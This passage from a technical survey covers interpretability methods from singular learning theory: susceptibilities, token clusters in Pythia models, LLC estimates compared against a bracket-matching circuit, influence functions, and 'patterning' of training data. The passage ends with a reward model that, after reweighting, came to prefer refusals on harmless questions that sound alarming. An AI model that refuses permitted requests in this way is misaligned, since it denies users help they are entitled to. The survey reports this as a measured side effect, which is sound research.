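Wang and colleagues studied the same model at four points in training. At each point, they computed 16 susceptibilities, one per head, for each of 260,000 tokens. They displayed the results with UMAP, which maps tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. The final map was long and thin because one component still accounted for 95% of the variance. They nicknamed it the "rainbow serpent" after the bands that appeared when they coloured tokens by type.

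At step 9,000, the repeated sequences were mixed in with the other tokens on the map, but by step 17,500 they had moved to one side. Over the same interval, the second component's share of their variance rose from 2.3% to 6.4%. Their average susceptibilities had begun to change at around step 2,000, when the induction heads began to rely more on the previous-token heads. The susceptibilities therefore roughly followed the circuit's known development.

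The induction heads are less distinct in the combined map than in the separate analysis of each layer. The map's second component is broadly positive for the first layer and negative for the second, so it largely contrasts the layers. The induction heads stand out in the second layer only because they are the least negative.

The map also showed an unexpected "spacing fin", a protrusion formed by some of the spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks. The tokens in the fin followed other spacing tokens, and those further out tended to follow longer runs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed a way of counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but they cannot explain how it would work.

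UMAP can create false groups, so the researchers varied its settings widely and dismissed any feature that did not appear every time. The fin also appeared in the other three models. It is therefore probably a real feature of the susceptibilities, but it may not reflect counting. Another space is much easier to predict after fifty spaces in a row than after one, and the fin could simply track this growing confidence. Baker and colleagues found little correlation between susceptibility and loss across all kinds of tokens, but that result may not hold for long runs of spaces. One could test the confidence explanation by comparing spaces that are equally predictable but follow runs of different lengths.

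The model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, often leaves spaces as separate tokens, so space tokens are unusually common. A model whose vocabulary has single tokens for long runs of spaces might have no fin.

The maps of all four models were similar, even though different heads performed induction in each. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence of a "universal body plan". However, the models shared an architecture and training data, and the authors coloured all four maps by the same token types. The similarity may therefore reflect regularities in the text more than how networks organise themselves.

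### Clusters of tokens

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) moved to a larger model, Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights. They computed susceptibilities for 32 components and 780,000 tokens, with 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile. They found groups of tokens directly from the susceptibilities and used UMAP only for illustration.

The analysis first subtracted each token's average susceptibility across components to remove the uniform pattern. It then linked each token to the 45 others with the most similar susceptibilities, with stronger links to closer neighbours. A good cluster has many links inside it and few leading out, so its conductance, the share of its links that lead out, is close to 0. A random set of tokens has a conductance close to 1.

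To find such clusters, the algorithm starts a random walk at one token. At each step, the walk has a small chance of jumping back to the start, so it visits nearby tokens most often. The algorithm ranks tokens by how often the walk visits them and cuts the ranking where the conductance is lowest. It rejects groups that have fewer than 20 tokens or include nearly every token the walk reached. It then sets aside the tokens it has processed and starts again from another token.

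This produced 510 clusters, which averaged 976 tokens each and together held about 64% of all tokens. The remaining tokens were in a dense central mass or were too isolated to cluster. The number of clusters and their boundaries depend on the thresholds, although Gordon and colleagues report that reasonable changes made little difference.

Many clusters grouped tokens by their role. Asterisks used for multiplication were in different clusters from those used for emphasis, and opening quotation marks were in different clusters from closing ones. One cluster contained the letters h, u, y, o and w used as variables after a multiplication sign, and another contained "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Some clusters corresponded to successive parts of the same structure, such as the opening bracket of an HTML tag, the tag's name and its closing bracket.

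Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters using the modes of Chen and Murfet. For example, suppose that a full stop is always followed by a capitalised word in a third of contexts, always by a new line in another third, and by either with equal probability in the rest. The first of the two modes, with a strength of 0.71, is the general tendency for either continuation to follow. The second, with a strength of 0.58, is the contrast between the two continuations, in which the ambiguous contexts have no weight.

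A token's susceptibility is provably a sum over pairs of modes, minus a constant. Each term is the pair's contribution to making that token follow its context, multiplied by the model's response to the pair. The first factor depends only on the data and the second only on the model. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons therefore have similar susceptibilities. If the model has not learned to distinguish capitals from new lines after a full stop, its response to that contrast should be near zero, so the contrast will not help separate their susceptibilities.

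On this account, the clusters indicate which distinctions in the text the model has learned. They don't show that the model handles each cluster by a separate mechanism, because two models that had learned the same distinctions in different ways could produce similar clusters. Gordon and colleagues go further, saying that the separation of function calls from lettered lists suggests different mechanisms for the two kinds of opening bracket. To establish that, one would have to change the relevant weights or activations and check whether the model got worse at only one use of the bracket.

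### Labels added afterwards

Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, wrote the cluster descriptions after the clustering was done, and the researchers reviewed them. They also examined 30 randomly chosen clusters, and in most of these, more than 90% of the tokens fitted a single theme. Random selection makes this result more informative, since a few hand-picked examples could make almost any method look good.

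A reader who has already seen a group of tokens can usually find something the tokens have in common. One label describes full stops "playing various roles except the end of a sentence", which would fit many unrelated full stops. Others cover newlines "in a variety of contexts" or closing brackets after expressions. A stricter check would give each label to someone who had not seen the cluster and ask them to pick out its members from a mixture of similar tokens. That would penalise vague labels, because a person told only to look for full stops could not tell one cluster's full stops from another's.

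Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers often find that a feature responds to a recognisable kind of text. No such dictionaries were available for Pythia-14M, so they made the comparison on three layers of Pythia-70M, each with a dictionary of 32,768 features.

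A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on at least 80% of a sample of the cluster's tokens. "Unusually active" meant that the feature's activation on a token was roughly in the top tenth of its activations across the surrounding 60 tokens. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a matching feature. Most of the matching features were active on less than 5% of tokens from other, randomly chosen clusters.

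Two very different methods often respond to the same tokens, which is encouraging, but the test is easy for clusters built around a single word. Three clusters for the word "and" all matched the same feature, and the clusters for four-space and eight-space indentation in code also shared a feature. The match confirms that "and" is a recognisable category, but not that it should be split into three groups. The feature's low rate of activity in the random comparison clusters is also unsurprising, since few of them contain "and". Comparing with other clusters of the same token would be a harder test.

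The other half of the clusters had no match, but this is not strong evidence against them. Several features can be active on one token, whereas the algorithm puts each token in at most one cluster, and the two methods used different models.

The same groups of tokens also formed clusters in five larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion weights, where their conductance was well below that of random sets. Clustering the larger models from scratch found only 241 to 358 clusters, most of which had also appeared in Pythia-14M. Larger models presumably distinguish more patterns, so the decline probably reflects the method. Gordon and colleagues mention that sampling is harder in larger models and that distances are less reliable when each token has hundreds of susceptibilities. Cost is another obstacle. Baker and colleagues put the price of measuring every attention head at a single training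 step at about \$2,000 for Pythia-410M and \$5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

### Comparison with plain noise

With the settings used for Pythia-14M, $n\beta = 3$ and $\gamma = 300$, the data outweigh the pull towards the trained weights only in directions with a curvature above 100. In flatter directions, the sampled weights are close to random noise. If simple noise gave the same results, the loss would have no effect on which weights are sampled.

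Gordon and colleagues tested this by setting $n\beta$ to zero. The sampler then draws from a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, regardless of the loss. They still recorded the losses at each draw and computed susceptibilities as usual.

| | Usual sampling | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the first component | 71% | 87% |
| Clusters found | 510 | 288 |
| Average tokens per cluster | 976 | 567 |
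| Approximate share of tokens in clusters | 64% | 21% |

With Gaussian noise, the components looked more alike, and each component's two sets of susceptibilities were only weakly to moderately correlated. The noise-based clusters also contained a narrower range of tokens. Opening and closing quotation marks were no longer separated. There was still a cluster for the symbol that begins a closing HTML tag, but none for the one that begins an opening tag.

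The loss affects the results even at a low $n\beta$. But plain noise also recovered 288 clusters, so much of the structure does not depend on staying in a low-loss region. A study that reports clusters without this baseline could credit singular learning theory with finding structure that any random changes to the weights would reveal.

The comparison is also confounded, because the Gaussian noise probably damages the model more than the usual sampler does. With $\gamma = 300$, the noise moves each weight by about 0.058 on average in every direction, including the steepest ones, where the usual sampler moves less. Severe damage raises the loss on most tokens together, which could by itself make the components look alike. A fairer baseline would shrink the noise until it raised the average loss as much as the usual draws do. If the clusters were still worse, the shape of the low-loss region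 would be the likely reason.

### Loss traces in a model with two tasks

The loss kernel compares inputs directly, whereas susceptibilities compare them through their effects on components. Adam and colleagues tested the loss kernel on a case where they had some idea of the right answer. They trained a two-layer transformer to perfect accuracy on both addition and division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. They gave each task its own input tokens to encourage the model to develop separate mechanisms.

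The researchers sampled nearby weights and correlated the loss traces of 10,000 inputs, half from an addition task and half from a division task. A map of the correlations showed one group for each task and a small third group for problems that divided zero by another number, where the answer is always zero. Covariances between inputs from different tasks were close to zero, and those within a task were much larger. Even a single score based on how far each input's loss rose separated the tasks with an AUROC of 0.931. The AUROC is the probability that the score ranks a random input from one task above a random input from the other, so 0.5 would be chance.

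The theory predicts this if the two tasks use separate weights, but Adam and colleagues acknowledge that they do not understand the model well enough to confirm that the tasks do.

Two tasks can use the same weights even if their losses are uncorrelated. Suppose one task's loss is $(u+v)^2$, the other's is $(u-v)^2$, and the training loss is their sum, $2u^2 + 2v^2$. Under the local posterior, $u$ and $v$ are then independent and have equal variance, so $u+v$ and $u-v$ are also independent. The two losses therefore have zero covariance, although both tasks use both weights. A lack of correlation is evidence that the tasks depend on different combinations of weights, but those combinations may still involve the same heads or neurons.

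The separate input tokens also complicate the test. A transformer stores a list of weights for each token in its vocabulary, so each task has some weights that the other never uses. Changes to those weights would produce some separation even if the two tasks shared everything after the input stage. Two tasks that share every input token except the operation sign would be a stricter test of the method.

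Adam and colleagues mapped 10,000 photographs using an image classifier, Inception-v1. Sampling took three hours on four high-end graphics processors. The map separated animals from objects, and dogs, birds and insects had their own regions. The grouping broadly matched WordNet, a dictionary that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. The same procedure showed no coherent structure before training. As training progressed, broad divisions appeared first and finer ones later, so the pattern must come from what the network learned rather than from the photographs alone.

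The most informative matches were between photographs with different labels. For example, a photograph of a fluffy coat correlated strongly with photographs of fluffy animals, which suggests that the classifier uses some of the same weights to process their texture.

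## Comparison with a circuit found by intervention

In small models, sampling often picks out sensible groups of heads and tokens. Ji and colleagues were the first to compare sampled quantities with an independently identified mechanism in a large pretrained model, Pythia-1B. They intervened on the model to find which components match brackets. They then measured how tightly the bracket task constrains each of the 144 components at 154 checkpoints saved during training, and compared the two sets of results.

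### The bracket task and its circuit

The model reads a string of nested brackets of four types and has to predict the next one. A closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening bracket. For example, the only legal closing bracket after "( [ ] {" is "}".

A simple algorithm solves the task with a stack, a list that changes only at its top. Each opening bracket adds its type to the top, each closing bracket removes the top entry, and the type on top determines the type of the next closing bracket. The researchers therefore know the exact value of every quantity the algorithm uses, such as the nesting depth or the distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket.

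Pythia-1B is only moderately good at predicting closing brackets. When the next token was a closing bracket, its top prediction was correct 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal there. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time.

To find the circuit, Ji and colleagues set each component's output to zero and measured the damage. They also started from a heavily ablated model and restored components one at a time until it recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct closing bracket over an incorrect one. Further tests, including one that replaces a component's output only on the route to a single later component, gave roles to 26 components in five stages:

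1. The first layer's MLP and eight heads encode the current token.
2. The MLPs of the next five layers and three heads update the stack.
3. Five heads in later layers read the bracket type on top of the stack.
4. One MLP turns that type into the matching closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs adjust the final prediction.

The evidence for the stack is strong. The researchers found 24 directions in the activations that encode which bracket type occupies each stack position. Removing these directions from the outputs of the second-stage components cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

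The description is incomplete, since keeping only the identified directions preserved 76% of the model's preference for the correct closing bracket. The last three MLPs also partly work against the right answer. Removing the directions that encode the answer from any one of these MLPs raised accuracy by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

### Measuring curvature where predictions stay the same

The loss for the local measurements is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the altered model's predictions and the trained model's. It is zero when the predictions are identical, so the trained weights are an exact minimum, as the estimator requires.

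Ji and colleagues changed one component at a time, in 128 random directions and their opposites. They measured each change relative to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix, so a radius of 0.1 means a weight typically moves by a tenth of that size. They accepted a change only if the KL divergence was at most 0.02, the ordinary loss changed by at most 0.1, accuracy changed by at most two percentage points, and no matrix moved by more than half its typical weight size. The limits on KL divergence, loss and accuracy also had to hold when the change was scaled down to a half and a quarter of its size.

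Inside this region, the average loss at radius $r$ is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[K] \approx A r^2 + B r^4$$

The first term comes from the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how fast the model's predictions change as its weights move in each direction. This matrix equals the Hessian for this loss. $A$, which Ji and colleagues call the Fisher trace, is half the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The quartic coefficient $B$ describes how far the loss departs from a parabola. Odd powers of $r$ cancel because every direction is paired with its opposite.

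When $n\beta$ is small enough, multiplying both terms by $n\beta$ gives the Fisher and quartic parts of the component's LLC estimate. In the third layer's MLP at the end of training, $A$ is 0.506 and $B$ is 1.215, so the quartic part is about 2.3% of the total at a radius of 0.1. It falls to 0.04% at a radius of 0.0125, because dividing the radius by eight divides the ratio of the quartic part to the Fisher part by 64.

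At larger $n\beta$, the Fisher part follows the quadratic formula given earlier. Ji and colleagues estimated each component's range of curvatures numerically, without sampling weights, which let them evaluate the Fisher part at any temperature. To estimate the quartic part, they drew weights from the Gaussian that the quadratic formula implies. With a radius of 0.0125 and $n\beta/\gamma = 10{,}000$, the median quartic part was 0.032% of the estimate.

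That is good evidence that curvature determines the LLC estimate very close to the trained weights. It is much weaker evidence about larger changes to the weights, because almost any smooth loss is approximately quadratic at a small enough radius. At a radius of 0.4, the quartic part already reached 9.5% in the settings that passed the sampling checks, and those checks excluded many cases.

The curvature measurements also make it hard to interpret the LLC as a count of constrained directions. The count grew about fourfold with each tenfold increase in $n\beta/\gamma$ between 10,000 and one million, and faster above that. It would have levelled off if the data fixed some directions and left the rest free. The curvatures had no gap between constrained and free directions, so the count depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses. This fits Vaintrob's objection that real networks have no natural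 cutoff.

### Agreement with ablation

At the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues ranked all 144 components twice, once by LLC estimate and once by how much zeroing each component changed the predictions. The rank correlation was 0.64, on a scale where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means unrelated ones. It was 0.51 among the heads alone and 0.80 among the 16 MLPs, so the agreement isn't only due to MLPs being larger than heads.

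For brackets in natural contexts, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among the heads it was slightly negative. This test had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one, and the researchers had not identified a circuit for such text. The size of the intervention doesn't explain the drop, since reducing each component's output by 1% gave a similar correlation of 0.19.

The LLC estimates depended heavily on the units of the noise, although the theoretical LLC doesn't depend on such choices. When the researchers added noise of the same absolute size to every weight, instead of noise in proportion to typical weight size, the correlations rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 in natural contexts.

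The researchers also compared how the Fisher trace and the effect of ablation changed during training. For each component, they calculated the partial rank correlation between the changes in the two quantities from one checkpoint to the next, controlling for changes in the model's loss, its weight sizes and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97% were positive. A second set of strings gave nearly the same result for the 33 components tested.

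But most of this agreement reflects a trend shared across the model. Replacing a component's own ablation effects with the median effects of all 144 components gave 0.50, and replacing them with those of another component chosen at random gave 0.26. The median was similar inside and outside the circuit, at 0.56 and 0.49. The Fisher trace can therefore indicate when the model as a whole is becoming more sensitive on this task, but it is a poor guide to which component is taking on a role.

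A component's Fisher trace may change because of weights elsewhere in the model. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that combined weights from one selected checkpoint with weights from the next. They attributed 21% of the change in the trace to the component's own weights, 35% to earlier layers and 44% to the rest of the model, mainly later layers. Late in training, the Fisher trace rose because the components' inputs had changed. The changes in the components' own weights would have lowered it on their own.

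Two other quantities were more specific to individual components. One is the curvature along the direction that scales the component's entire output up or down. Its median correlation with the changes in ablation effects was 0.97. A high correlation is unsurprising, because ablation moves further along the same direction until the output is zero. Computing this curvature doesn't require sampling.

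The other was the count of constrained directions with $n\beta/\gamma$ set to one million. This count is closer to what the LLC is meant to measure. Changes in the count had a median correlation of 0.47 with changes in ablation effects for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for components inside it. Ji and colleagues conclude that a circuit component becomes more important mainly along directions that are already constrained, which raises the Fisher trace but not the count.

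An LLC could stay the same while a mechanism it covers becomes much stronger. In a one-weight model whose output is $s\theta$ plus fixed random noise, the data determine $\theta$ for any non-zero $s$, so the LLC is always 1/2. But the effect of setting $\theta$ to zero grows with $s^2$ and can be arbitrarily large or small.

Measuring components separately can also miss mechanisms that several of them share. At step 32,000, zeroing all eight heads in the first layer reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket by 2.80, while the effects of zeroing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces tracked the total of the separate effects (0.71) but not the joint effect (0.03).

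Ji and colleagues also tested a measure of how changing one component alters the model's response to another. They compared it over training with the interaction observed when ablating both components. The median correlation was about 0.15 for pairs within the circuit and 0.05 for other pairs. This difference appeared in three independent sets of strings, but the correlations are weak.

### How far the draws travel

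The main challenge to earlier work comes from Ji and colleagues, who ran SGLD on the same model. Their runs lasted 160 steps and covered five components and the whole model at four checkpoints. They first used $n\beta = 1.77$ with a very weak pull, then the standard software's settings of $\gamma = 100$ and $n\beta = 636$, and finally an extremely strong pull.

| Settings | Median distance moved, relative to typical weight size | Runs ending in the region | Loss on closing brackets, whole final model |
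|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | 0 | | 1.38 |
| Very weak pull | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Standard, step size 0.00001 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, step size 0.0001 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| $\gamma = 1{,}000{,}000$ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

Guessing uniformly among the 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so under the first settings the sampled model had lost nearly all its ability to predict brackets. In the third row, the loss fell below the trained model's because the sampler was in effect training the model on the bracket strings. Most of the LLC estimates under the standard settings were negative, with a median of −172 in the third row.

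The negative estimates are partly due to the choice of task, since a model trained on general text is not at a minimum of the loss on brackets alone. The distance moved is a more general problem because the noise almost entirely determines it. At a step size of 0.00001, 160 steps of noise move each weight by about 0.04, regardless of the text.

Keeping the weights to within about 0.05 of their typical size would require a $\gamma$ of roughly 700,000. At $n\beta = 636$, the data would then outweigh the pull toward the trained weights only in directions with curvature above about 1,100. Ji and colleagues therefore say that a pull this strong leaves only the prior, the Gaussian around the trained weights.

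The researchers tried raising $n\beta$ along with $\gamma$ on seven components, using a more exact sampler that rejects some steps to correct its errors. Wherever the runs passed the convergence checks inside the region, the estimate was proportional to $n\beta$, so the loss had hardly affected where the draws went. At an $n\beta$ of 100,000 or more, many runs failed the checks because steep directions forced the sampler to take small steps, and it explored the flat directions too slowly.

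Are the published estimates for large models local, then? Ji and colleagues did not rerun those studies, which used samplers that adapt the step size to each weight, as Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend for large networks. But the published settings give the distance a weight would eventually move in a free direction:

| Study | $\gamma$ | $n\beta$ | Eventual spread of a free weight | Curvature at which the data match the pull |
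|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Pythia | 300 | 30 | 0.058 | 10 |
| Gordon and colleagues, Pythia-14M | 300 | 3 | 0.058 | 100 |
| Wang and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 50,000 | 300 | 0.0045 | 167 |

The distances that Ji and colleagues report imply a typical weight of about 0.013 to 0.024 in Pythia-1B, so a spread of 0.058 is two to four times the size of a typical weight. The compression study used only 100 steps for this model, but even plain SGLD with the study's step size would cover about three-quarters of that spread in 100 steps. The study's estimates also imply large rises in loss, so they are probably not local in the sense Ji and colleagues use.

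Wang and colleagues used a much stronger pull for their Gemma model, a reward model that scores other models' answers. If its weights are about as large as Pythia-1B's, the draws would move them by only 0.2 to 0.35 of their typical size, which is far closer to the region where predictions are preserved. But with a pull this strong, the data outweigh it only in very steep directions, so most of the movement is close to plain noise.

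### Whether sampling adds anything to curvature

Inside the region, it adds almost nothing to the LLC estimate. At the final checkpoint, the sampled estimates and the Fisher trace ranked the components almost identically, with a correlation of 0.997. Draws that are nearly pure noise can still measure total curvature accurately, but then SGLD is unnecessary, because one can add random noise to the weights and average the rise in loss, or compute the curvature directly.

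The case for sampling is stronger outside the region. To test when the model learned the distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket, Ji and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates this distance from the activations. On strings with two bracket types, the share of variation it explained rose from 3% before training to 68% at the end.

With four bracket types, the SGLD estimates under the very weak pull had a median correlation of 0.46 with the probe's success, after controlling for the model's loss, weight sizes and training step. All the local quantities correlated more weakly, at −0.23 for the Fisher trace, 0.06 for the quartic coefficient and 0.09 for the count of constrained directions.

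The same estimates also helped identify components that support this variable. The researchers ablated 27 early components one at a time, fitting a new probe after each ablation. At the final checkpoint, the loss of information had a correlation of 0.59 with the SGLD estimates, compared with 0.45 for the effect of ablation on the model's preference for the correct bracket.

There are several reasons for caution about the tracking result:

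- It concerns the gradual course of training. For changes between neighbouring checkpoints, the correlation was only 0.02, so the estimates would not show exactly when the variable forms.
- Weight size explains part of it. Noise of a fixed size disturbs small weights more, and allowing for this lowered the correlation from 0.61 to 0.46. With two bracket types, it was only 0.24.
- All 144 components were compared with the same probe, so their agreement does not amount to 144 separate confirmations.

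The result also provides little support for the local posterior itself. At a typical step, the loss gradient's contribution was about a hundred-thousandth the size of the noise. Removing the gradient entirely raised the average loss at the final checkpoint from 10.56 to 11.59, so the gradient did have some effect. But large random changes to the weights, with no preference for low loss, might have tracked the variable just as well, and nobody has run that comparison across training.

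Nonlocal estimates may still be useful for predicting how well a model withstands large changes. The compression study allowed rounding to raise the loss by 0.5, five times the limit Ji and colleagues set, so it makes sense that estimates from distant draws tracked compressibility. But the study did not compare these estimates with the Fisher trace, so it doesn't show that they predict compressibility better than curvature does.

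All of Ji and colleagues' evidence comes from one model and one synthetic task, and most of it from one batch of strings. The model also performs the task imperfectly, and results might differ for a task it had mastered or for a mechanism that operates only on rare inputs. The local measurements average over all the closing brackets, which could hide a mechanism that operates on only a few of them.

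Nor did they test the loss traces of individual inputs, which anomaly detection relies on and which can register effects that gradients miss.

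## Retraining tests of the sampled connections

Researchers have tested whether sampled covariances predict the effects of retraining on changed data. Some have retrained networks on many random subsets of their data and compared the resulting losses with the predictions. Others have used the covariances to choose a change in the data, then retrained to see whether the model changed as intended.

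### Predicting the losses of retrained models

The most direct test is to leave out one training example, retrain the network, and measure the loss on another input, but this takes a full training run per example. Kreer and colleagues used the linear datamodelling score, which needs fewer runs. They retrained a network on 100 random subsets of its data, predicted the losses for each subset by adding up the influences of the examples in it, and computed the rank correlation between predicted and measured losses. The score would be 1 for a perfect method and about 0 for a useless one.

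Their main test used ResNet-9, an image classifier with about two million weights, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They repeated the whole experiment five times. The BIF and EK-FAC scored about the same, with the BIF slightly ahead when the pool of training examples was small and EK-FAC slightly ahead, within the margin of error, when the pool was large. Both consistently beat TRAK, a method that compares gradients after compressing them, and the plain product of gradients. TRAK normally averages over several trained models, but here it had only one.

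Kreer and colleagues varied $n\beta$ from 100 to 3,000 and $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 100,000, and the BIF's scores hardly changed as long as the run had a burn-in period and the loss had settled. Across these settings, the curvature at which the data constrain the weights as strongly as the pull does ranges from about 0.3 to 1,000. Good predictions therefore don't seem to require a particular distribution of draws.

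One weakness of the test is that the scores varied substantially between the five repeats, although the methods largely agreed within each repeat. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions in general miss part of the effect of changing the data. Another weakness is that they computed the influences on a network trained for eight passes through the data, but trained the comparison networks for only one.

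The BIF did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M 100 times, each time on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. EK-FAC scored 0.221, the product of gradients 0.198 and the BIF 0.110, its best result in a wide search over settings. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models. That is plausible, because even pure noise around the trained weights should roughly reproduce the product of gradients with enough draws. But they also varied only the attention weights in their language experiments, so the BIF may have missed connections that run through the MLPs.

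Which method is faster depends on the size of the model and the number of queries. On ResNet-9, EK-FAC was about five times faster. On the largest Pythia models in the comparison, with 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the BIF was about 100 times faster. EK-FAC must first fit an approximation to the Hessian, which takes up 41 GiB for Pythia-2.8B, but can reuse it for any number of queries. The BIF skips this step but requires the loss on every example at every draw. Kreer and colleagues did not retrain the larger models, so they did not show that the BIF is accurate at that scale.

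A high influence score can also be hard to interpret. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of GPT-2-type models, one on all the data and one without the sentences containing a particular grammatical pattern or fact, so they knew which sentences had taught the model that pattern or fact. On average, three gradient-based methods picked out relevant examples, but these did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. Sindlinger and colleagues did not test the BIF, but it behaves much like a damped classical influence function, so it probably has the same problem. Two texts with correlated losses may share something other than the feature a researcher has in mind.

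### Influence changes during training

A BIF computed at the end of training describes only the finished network. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) computed the BIF throughout training and found that one example's influence on another can rise, fall and change sign.

Lee and colleagues began with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of a few animals and plants. It first learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Early on, more weight on "dog" lowers the loss on "sparrow", because both are animals. Once the network starts to separate mammals from birds, more weight on "dog" raises that loss. The BIF peaks as each new distinction emerges. When they left out "dog" and retrained, the changes in loss over time followed a similar pattern. Leaving examples out for only a short period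 had the largest effect when the BIF was at its peak.

The paper explains the peaks by supposing that the posterior is split between two regions of weights, one from before the network learned the new distinction and one from after. If a draw is equally likely to come from either region, and the losses on two examples are lower by 0.4 and 0.2 in the second region, the split adds 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.02 to their covariance. But draws that stay near one set of trained weights would seldom reach both regions. The damped classical influence function also showed similar changes in this network, so the explanation may be unnecessary. The retraining results support the measured influences whether or not this explanation is right.

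In Pythia models, the influence between tokens that continue a repeated sequence grew from about step 128 to step 30,000 and then declined. Earlier research found that the induction circuit strengthens and weakens at about the same times. Opening and closing brackets helped each other at first and later hindered each other. In a small language model, giving repeated sequences more weight sped up the induction circuit's development much more when done just as the circuit began to form than when done earlier.

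An example that was essential early in training may have little influence, or the opposite influence, on the finished network. This limits how well a BIF computed at the end of training can predict the result of retraining from scratch.

### Patterning

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, proposed using the response matrix in reverse. The researcher chooses how some observables should change, calculates which change in the data should cause this, and retrains on the changed data. If $\chi$ is the response matrix, the new weight of example $j$ in the training loss is

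$$\rho_j = 1 + \alpha s_j, \qquad s = \chi^{\top}(\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1}\,d\mu$$

Here $d\mu$ lists the desired changes, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. Many reweightings have the same predicted effect, and this formula gives the one with the smallest sum of squared changes to the weights. The factor $(\chi\chi^{\top})^{-1}$ corrects for observables that tend to move together.

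In the earlier example of three pictures, the susceptibilities of the loss on plane B were −0.004 for plane A, −0.008 for plane B and +0.012 for the patched frog. To lower that loss, we set $d\mu = -1$ and $\alpha = 0.005$. The formula then gives plane A a weight of 1.09, plane B 1.18 and the frog 0.73. The predicted fall in the average loss is 0.005, and an exact reweighting of the five draws gives almost the same answer.

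Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the small two-layer transformer. They took the tokens at the induction end of the second component and multiplied their weight in the training loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, training four models for each value. With a multiplier of 0, induction heads hardly formed. With multipliers of 2 and 4 they formed sooner, and the models with a multiplier of 4 often had three instead of the usual one or two. This confirms that the component picks out data that matter for induction. But the tokens were mostly continuations of repeated sequences, so a simple rule for finding repetitions would presumably have worked too.

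A harder test used a transformer trained to distinguish correctly nested strings of round brackets from incorrect ones. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets of each kind. Its accuracy on the missing strings is close to 1 if it checks the nesting and close to 0 if it counts.

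In theory, when two solutions have the same loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. Strings that were correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end raised the LLC of the nesting solution. They generated more of these strings, added them to the data and trained 100 networks. Mean accuracy on the missing strings fell from 0.310 to 0.004, so all the networks had learned to count.

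A different set of added strings raised the mean to 0.497, as intended. They were meant to do this by raising the LLC of the counting solution, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and lowered that of the nesting solution more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear prediction.

### Reducing style bias in a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a bias in reward models, whose scores developers use to train chatbots. A reward model learns from pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. The chosen answer is often the longer one, so reward models tend to give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, even when those answers are wrong.

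RM-Bench, a test of reward models, measures this bias by presenting each answer in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. The correct answer has the richer style in Easy comparisons, the styles match in Normal ones, and the wrong answer has the richer style in Hard ones. Wang and colleagues used the losses on these three groups as observables. They sampled around a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B, Google's nine-billion-weight model, and computed susceptibilities for all the training pairs. Their target was to raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on Normal and Hard ones. They also tried a finer target with 15 observables, one for each combination of difficulty and subject.

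After retraining, the mean accuracies over five random seeds were as follows, in per cent:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, 3 observables | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, 15 observables | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three observables, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2, and accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0. The model relied much less on style but was no better overall at recognising correct answers. Hard accuracy rose by 36 points on chat questions but by only 0.3 on code. The finer target improved the model's overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered its score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, by 4.3 points.

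These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench to define the target and measure the result, and consulted both benchmarks when choosing the target and its strength. Better data can also achieve far more. A Llama-based reward model trained on a carefully selected set of 26 million pairs scores 86.5% on Hard.

### Tracing a side effect

The three-observable target reduced easy accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% in one category of RM-Bench. This category contains harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response is a helpful answer and the wrong one is a refusal.

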